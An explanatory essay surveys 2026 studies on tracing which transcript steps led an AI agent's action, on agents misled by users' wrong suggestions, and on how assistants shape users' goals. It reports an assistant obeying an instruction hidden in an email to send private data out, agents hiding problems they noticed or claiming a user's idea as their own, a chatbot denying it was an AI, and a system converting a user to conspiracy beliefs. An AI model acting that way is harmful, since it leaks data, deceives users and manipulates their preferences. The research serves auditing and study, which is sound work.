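In a long coding session, the sentence that led to an action may be hundreds of steps back. Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Why Behind the Action*, look for it by measuring how much each step raised the probability of the action. Their software reveals the transcript to a model one step at a time. After each step, it calculates how likely the model would be to take the action that the agent really took. If a is the action and C₁ to Cᵢ are the steps so far, then

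gain of step i = log P(a | C₁ … Cᵢ) − log P(a | C₁ … Cᵢ₋₁)

Suppose the probability of building the membership page is 0.1 percent after the teacher's request, 10 percent after the assistant's suggestion and 90 percent after her reply. The suggestion multiplies the probability by 100, a gain of 4.6 in natural logarithms, and the reply multiplies it by 9, a gain of 2.2. The suggestion therefore scores about twice as high, although the teacher could have stopped the project by saying no. The score measures what made the action more likely, not who had the authority to decide.

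The software then examines the sentences within the high-scoring steps. It calculates how far the action's probability drops when a sentence is missing, and how well it holds up when the model sees only that sentence:

drop = log P(a | all the text) − log P(a | all the text except the sentence)

hold = log P(a | the sentence alone) − log P(a | all the text)

The sentence's score is the sum of the two. The term for all the text cancels, so the score compares the sentence alone with the rest of the text.

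Qian and colleagues tested this on eight transcripts they had constructed with Llama 3.1 70B. Five people marked the sentences they thought most likely to have led to the action, and a sentence counted as correct only if all five had marked it. The top-ranked sentence was correct 94 percent of the time, compared with 81 percent for a method that only removes sentences. Those percentages match 15 and 13 passages out of 16, a difference of only two passages. The test also measures agreement with human readers, who may be wrong about what influenced the model.

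In one transcript, the user influenced the assistant. The assistant had instructions to encourage extreme frugality, but the user reported that an expensive laptop had helped them earn $800. When the user later asked about a $1,000 chair, the assistant recommended it, and the laptop story received the highest score. In another transcript, the decisive text was an instruction hidden in an email, which came from neither the user nor the assistant. The assistant obeyed it and sent private data to an outsider.

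### One action, several sources

The idea of a membership on the membership page came from the assistant, and the £40 price came from the teacher. A single ranking of the steps that influenced the page would mix the two, so *Auditing Agent Actions Through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues, 2026) has the investigator ask a specific question, such as where the £40 came from.

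Their software first describes an alternative action that lacks the detail in question, here a membership page with no commitment to £40. It asks a small model to choose between the real action and the alternative, and calculates how sensitive that choice is to each word in the transcript. Words that resemble the question then receive extra weight:

weight = sensitivity × e^(similarity / τ)

The number τ controls how much the resemblance matters. Three small models each rank the steps by adding up the weights in each step and correcting for its length. If they agree on the top step, the software names it as the source. Otherwise, a fourth model chooses among their leading candidates.

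None of these models has to be the one that acted. This is practical because companies often sell access to a model without revealing its internal calculations. But it also means the scores show what other models are sensitive to.

Liu and colleagues built a benchmark of 1,396 questions about simulated agent tasks. On the 1,041 questions in the main test, their system found the correct source 64.5 percent of the time, compared with 60.4 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.6, the best of the models they simply asked to read the whole transcript. Accuracy differed greatly between types of question.

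| Question | Liu and colleagues' system | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Which rule governed the action? | 85.9% | 54.3% |
| Which earlier failure led to it? | 41.6% | 22.2% |
| What led to an unsafe action? | 94.8% | 98.8% |
| Where did a particular value come from? | 36.5% | 67.7% |

The last row matters most for separating a user's contribution from an assistant's. In 73 percent of its errors on those questions, the system chose a later mention of the value instead of the first. In one example, a ZIP code first appeared in a customer's order history at step 12, but the system named step 17, where the agent reused it. If the system made the same mistake on the pottery transcript, it would trace the membership to the teacher's reply instead of the assistant's suggestion, and so present the assistant's idea as hers.

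The benchmark's answers are also open to some dispute. Reviewers flagged 246 of the 1,396 questions because another source seemed plausible, and resolved those cases by discussion.

Liu and colleagues warn that their traces describe evidence in the visible history, and don't establish what caused the action inside the model or assign responsibility for it. Qian and colleagues' method comes closer to identifying a cause, because removing a sentence and recalculating is an experiment on the model. But nobody can run that experiment on the teacher, so neither method can show why she said yes.

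### When the user's suggestion defeats the user's goal

A user's words can also fail to show what the user wants. In the XY problem, someone asks about the solution they have in mind (X) instead of the problem they need to solve (Y). A driver might ask how to install a louder stereo when the problem is a rattling engine.

*XYEval* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests how AI agents respond to plausible but wrong suggestions. It adds one to each task in six existing benchmarks, usually beginning with "I think". The suggestion is an opinion rather than an order, so the original task and its correct solution still apply. Scores fell in 29 of the 30 combinations of five models and six benchmarks. The largest drop was on a set of command-line tasks, where Gemini 3.1 Pro's success rate fell from 67.4 to 36.0 percent, a relative drop of 46.7 percent. Claude Opus 4.8 was generally the most resistant,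 with drops of 6 to 16 percent.

This is unusually good evidence of influence because the researchers inserted the suggestions themselves and changed nothing else in each task. On four of the benchmarks, they also told three Gemini models exactly which suggestion to ignore, and most of the losses shrank or disappeared.

An agent that follows such advice from the user fails to do what the user wanted. An investigator who read only the advice and the resulting change might conclude that the user had wanted that result.

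The agent may also notice a problem and not tell the user. In simulated customer service, agents usually recognized the problem in their written reasoning, but even when they did, the three Gemini models failed to mention it to the user in 23 to 34 percent of cases. A user who then approves the change does so without knowing about a problem the agent had already identified.

### Who gets the credit for an idea

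Wu and colleagues noticed that agents sometimes presented the user's bad suggestion as their own idea. In one programming task, the user proposed changing how a login form cleans up usernames. The agent later wrote, "Initially, I thought this was just a data cleaning problem". In another task, the agent called the user's theory "My gut feeling".

To measure this, the researchers had a language model collect every claim in the agents' text about who authored something and sort the claims into first person ("my proposed fix") and third person ("the user suggested"). The model then judged whether each claim concerned the misleading suggestion. The researchers also ran the check on the same tasks without the suggestion, because an agent might come up with the same wrong idea unaided and the judging model makes mistakes. In both models they examined, the rate of first-person claims about the suggested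 idea was more than twice as high with the suggestion as without it.

The comparison makes it hard to dismiss the effect as coincidence, but "I thought" isn't necessarily a claim of authorship. Someone persuaded by a colleague's theory can honestly say "I think" when stating it. This ambiguity adds to the known problems with using written reasoning as evidence of intent, so an investigator should look for the idea's first appearance in the transcript instead of relying on the agent's account. The teacher's account needs the same check. She may truthfully tell friends that she decided to start a membership but leave out who suggested it.

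### How assistants influence people

Persuasion by a chatbot is easier to study when researchers know the chatbot's goal. In *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?*, Yun, Taranova and Wang (2026) had 22 adults talk to a chatbot called Day for about a month. Participants didn't know that Day's instructions contained one of two conversational goals, either to stay on a topic and dig deeper or to get bored and change the subject. At the end, the researchers interviewed the participants and revealed Day's goals and the profile it had kept of them.

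The study sorts control of a conversation by who exercises it (the human, the AI or both together) and by four kinds of activity:

- Intention is forming a goal.
- Execution is carrying it out.
- Adaptation is adjusting to the other party.
- Delimitation is setting limits.

In the pottery example, the intention to sell memberships would be a hybrid, the execution would belong to the AI, and the teacher would set a limit by fixing the price. "Hybrid" is a fair description of how the goal arose, but it doesn't show how much each party contributed.

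Yun and colleagues found that control shifted from turn to turn. Participants sometimes felt pushed when Day persisted with a topic and felt that it was taking over when it changed the subject. One said that it had "a mind of its own". Learning about the hidden goals made some feel more in control, while others felt that someone had been secretly influencing them.

The study is about how people experienced the conversation, so it can't show whether their goals changed. People could also be wrong about where Day's behavior came from. Changing the subject felt like Day's own wish, but Day was following an instruction the researchers had written. They had also told Day to present itself as human, and when one participant asked how an AI could eat pizza, Day denied being an AI.

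*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain et al., 2026) analyzed 1.5 million conversations on Anthropic's Claude.ai from one week in December 2025. It defines people as disempowered to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgments don't reflect their own values, or their actions conflict with those values. Transcripts seldom reveal a person's values, so the study mainly measures the potential for each kind of disempowerment. For example, a user who hands personal decisions to the assistant could end up acting against their own values.

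| Finding | Rate |
|---|---|
| Severe potential for distorted beliefs | 0.076% of conversations |
| Signs that distorted beliefs had actually taken hold | 0.048% |
| Signs that a user had acted against their own values | 0.018% |
| Moderate or severe potential of any kind, relationships and lifestyle | About 8% |
| Moderate or severe potential of any kind, software development | Below 1% |

Sharma and colleagues think the second and third rates are probably underestimates, because someone who regrets a decision may never return to tell the assistant. The model Claude Opus 4.5 did the classifying, and more than 95 percent of its ratings were within one level of a human's, which is a loose standard on a four-level scale.

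Some users sent messages that the assistant had written for them and immediately regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". Most users who had adopted distorted beliefs kept them and expressed no regret. Users also gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment. So the teacher's enthusiasm for the membership is evidence that she liked the idea at the time, but only weak evidence that it fits her deeper values.

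Relying on advice doesn't by itself make a decision less one's own. Sharma and colleagues compare this reliance to that of a patient who depends on a doctor for both treatment and information. The doctor could use that position to override what the patient wants, but might not.

### The user's own goal

If the assistant helped form the goal, identifying "the teacher's own goal" requires choosing which version of her counts as the authority on what she wants. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes this problem for designers who have to decide which of a person's preferences an AI should serve. It models the person as having a different reward function for each state of mind, so the same event can be good according to one and bad according to another.

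In their example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories. He would initially rate this at −100, but the first showing makes him a believer, and he rates each later one at +100. If each showing is scored by his view at the time, the total is −100 after one, 0 after two and +100 after three. A system that maximizes this total over three or more steps will therefore convert him. Under his original reward function, the system should never have shown him the material, but under his new one it should always do so.

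We can't determine from the numbers whether to believe Bob as he was before the influence or as he is after it. Carroll and colleagues point out that the same mathematics can describe a case where the influence seems desirable. For example, if Bob came to love opera instead, we might call the influence education.

We can put the teacher's case in the same form. Suppose that before the conversation she would rate a year of running memberships at −2, compared with just having the booking page fixed, and that after a year of steady income she rates it at +3. Suppose also that without the assistant, there was a one-in-four chance that another teacher would have persuaded her to run memberships.

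| Reference point | Rating of the membership |
|---|---|
| Before the exchange | −2 |
| On later reflection | +3 |
| Without the AI | 0.75 × (−2) + 0.25 × 3 = −0.75 |

One advantage of using the user's goal from before the exchange is that this assistant couldn't have influenced it, and her first message is some evidence of what it was. Using it also respects people who deliberately bind themselves. Carroll and colleagues imagine Alice, who asks her assistant to refuse any later request for unhealthy food and then asks for fast food. But always using the earlier goal would ignore what the user learns during the exchange, and many people consult an assistant because they haven't decided yet. The opening request may also be a bad statement of the goal, as in the XY problem. Serving an old goal can even make someone miserable, as in an example Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher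 Derek Parfit, in which Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet but he would hate the life once he had it.

Later reflection draws on experience. After a year, the teacher knows what running a membership involves, and the users who said "it wasn't me" had learned something about their own values. The weakness is that the influence may last. Bob would endorse his conversion, and most of the users with distorted beliefs kept them. Carroll and colleagues argue that rewarding a system for people's final judgment leaves it free to change that judgment. In hindsight, people also mix up goals and luck. If the pottery studio floods and the teacher has to refund every member, she may regret a decision that was entirely her own.

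The most direct way to isolate the assistant's effect is to compare what the person wants with what they would have wanted without the AI. Researchers could estimate this effect across many people by giving a random half of them an assistant that makes no suggestions. For one teacher, though, nobody can observe what she would have wanted after a year without the AI, and "without the AI" might mean no assistant or one that only fixed the booking page. What she would have wanted would also depend on who else she happened to meet. And preferences that develop without an AI aren't necessarily better. A good tutor or therapist changes what people want, and using preferences formed without that help as the reference point would count the change against the tutor or therapist.

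Carroll and colleagues compare eight such standards and find flaws in all of them. The most cautious standard allows an AI to act only if every version of the person that the AI could bring about would be at least as happy with the result as with the AI doing nothing. This standard would forbid the membership, because the teacher's earlier self objects to it. In many situations, the standard would forbid the AI from acting at all.

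The first reference point helps an investigator see whether the goal was new, the second whether the person stands by it, and the third whether the assistant made the difference. When all three agree, it is fairly safe to call the goal the user's own. When they disagree, as they do here, the investigator has to say which question matters before deciding whether the goal is "her own."

### Influence between people

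One could reply that none of this is special to AI. Advertisers, teachers, therapists and friends also change what people want, and we don't usually excuse someone because another person gave them the idea. If a friend had suggested the membership, the teacher would still have to answer to customers who complained about the automatic renewals, because she understood the proposal, could have refused it, and chose the price.

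This seems right about responsibility. An investigator can hold a person responsible for what they ordered without tracing the goal to its ultimate origin, which would be impossible for most human goals anyway. But the reply doesn't show that the goal was hers before the conversation, and it applies only if the influence was ordinary. We excuse people, at least partly, when someone has deceived or coerced them or exploited a crisis. Sharma and colleagues found signs of severe vulnerability in about one conversation in 300, and Day's denial that it was an AI was plainly deceptive.

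An adviser's own interests matter too. Suppose the coding assistant's company earned a fee on every membership payment and had secretly instructed the assistant to recommend memberships. The transcript would look the same. The teacher would still have to answer to her customers for the renewals, but she would have good reason to complain about the company. The membership would also have served the company's goal as well as hers.
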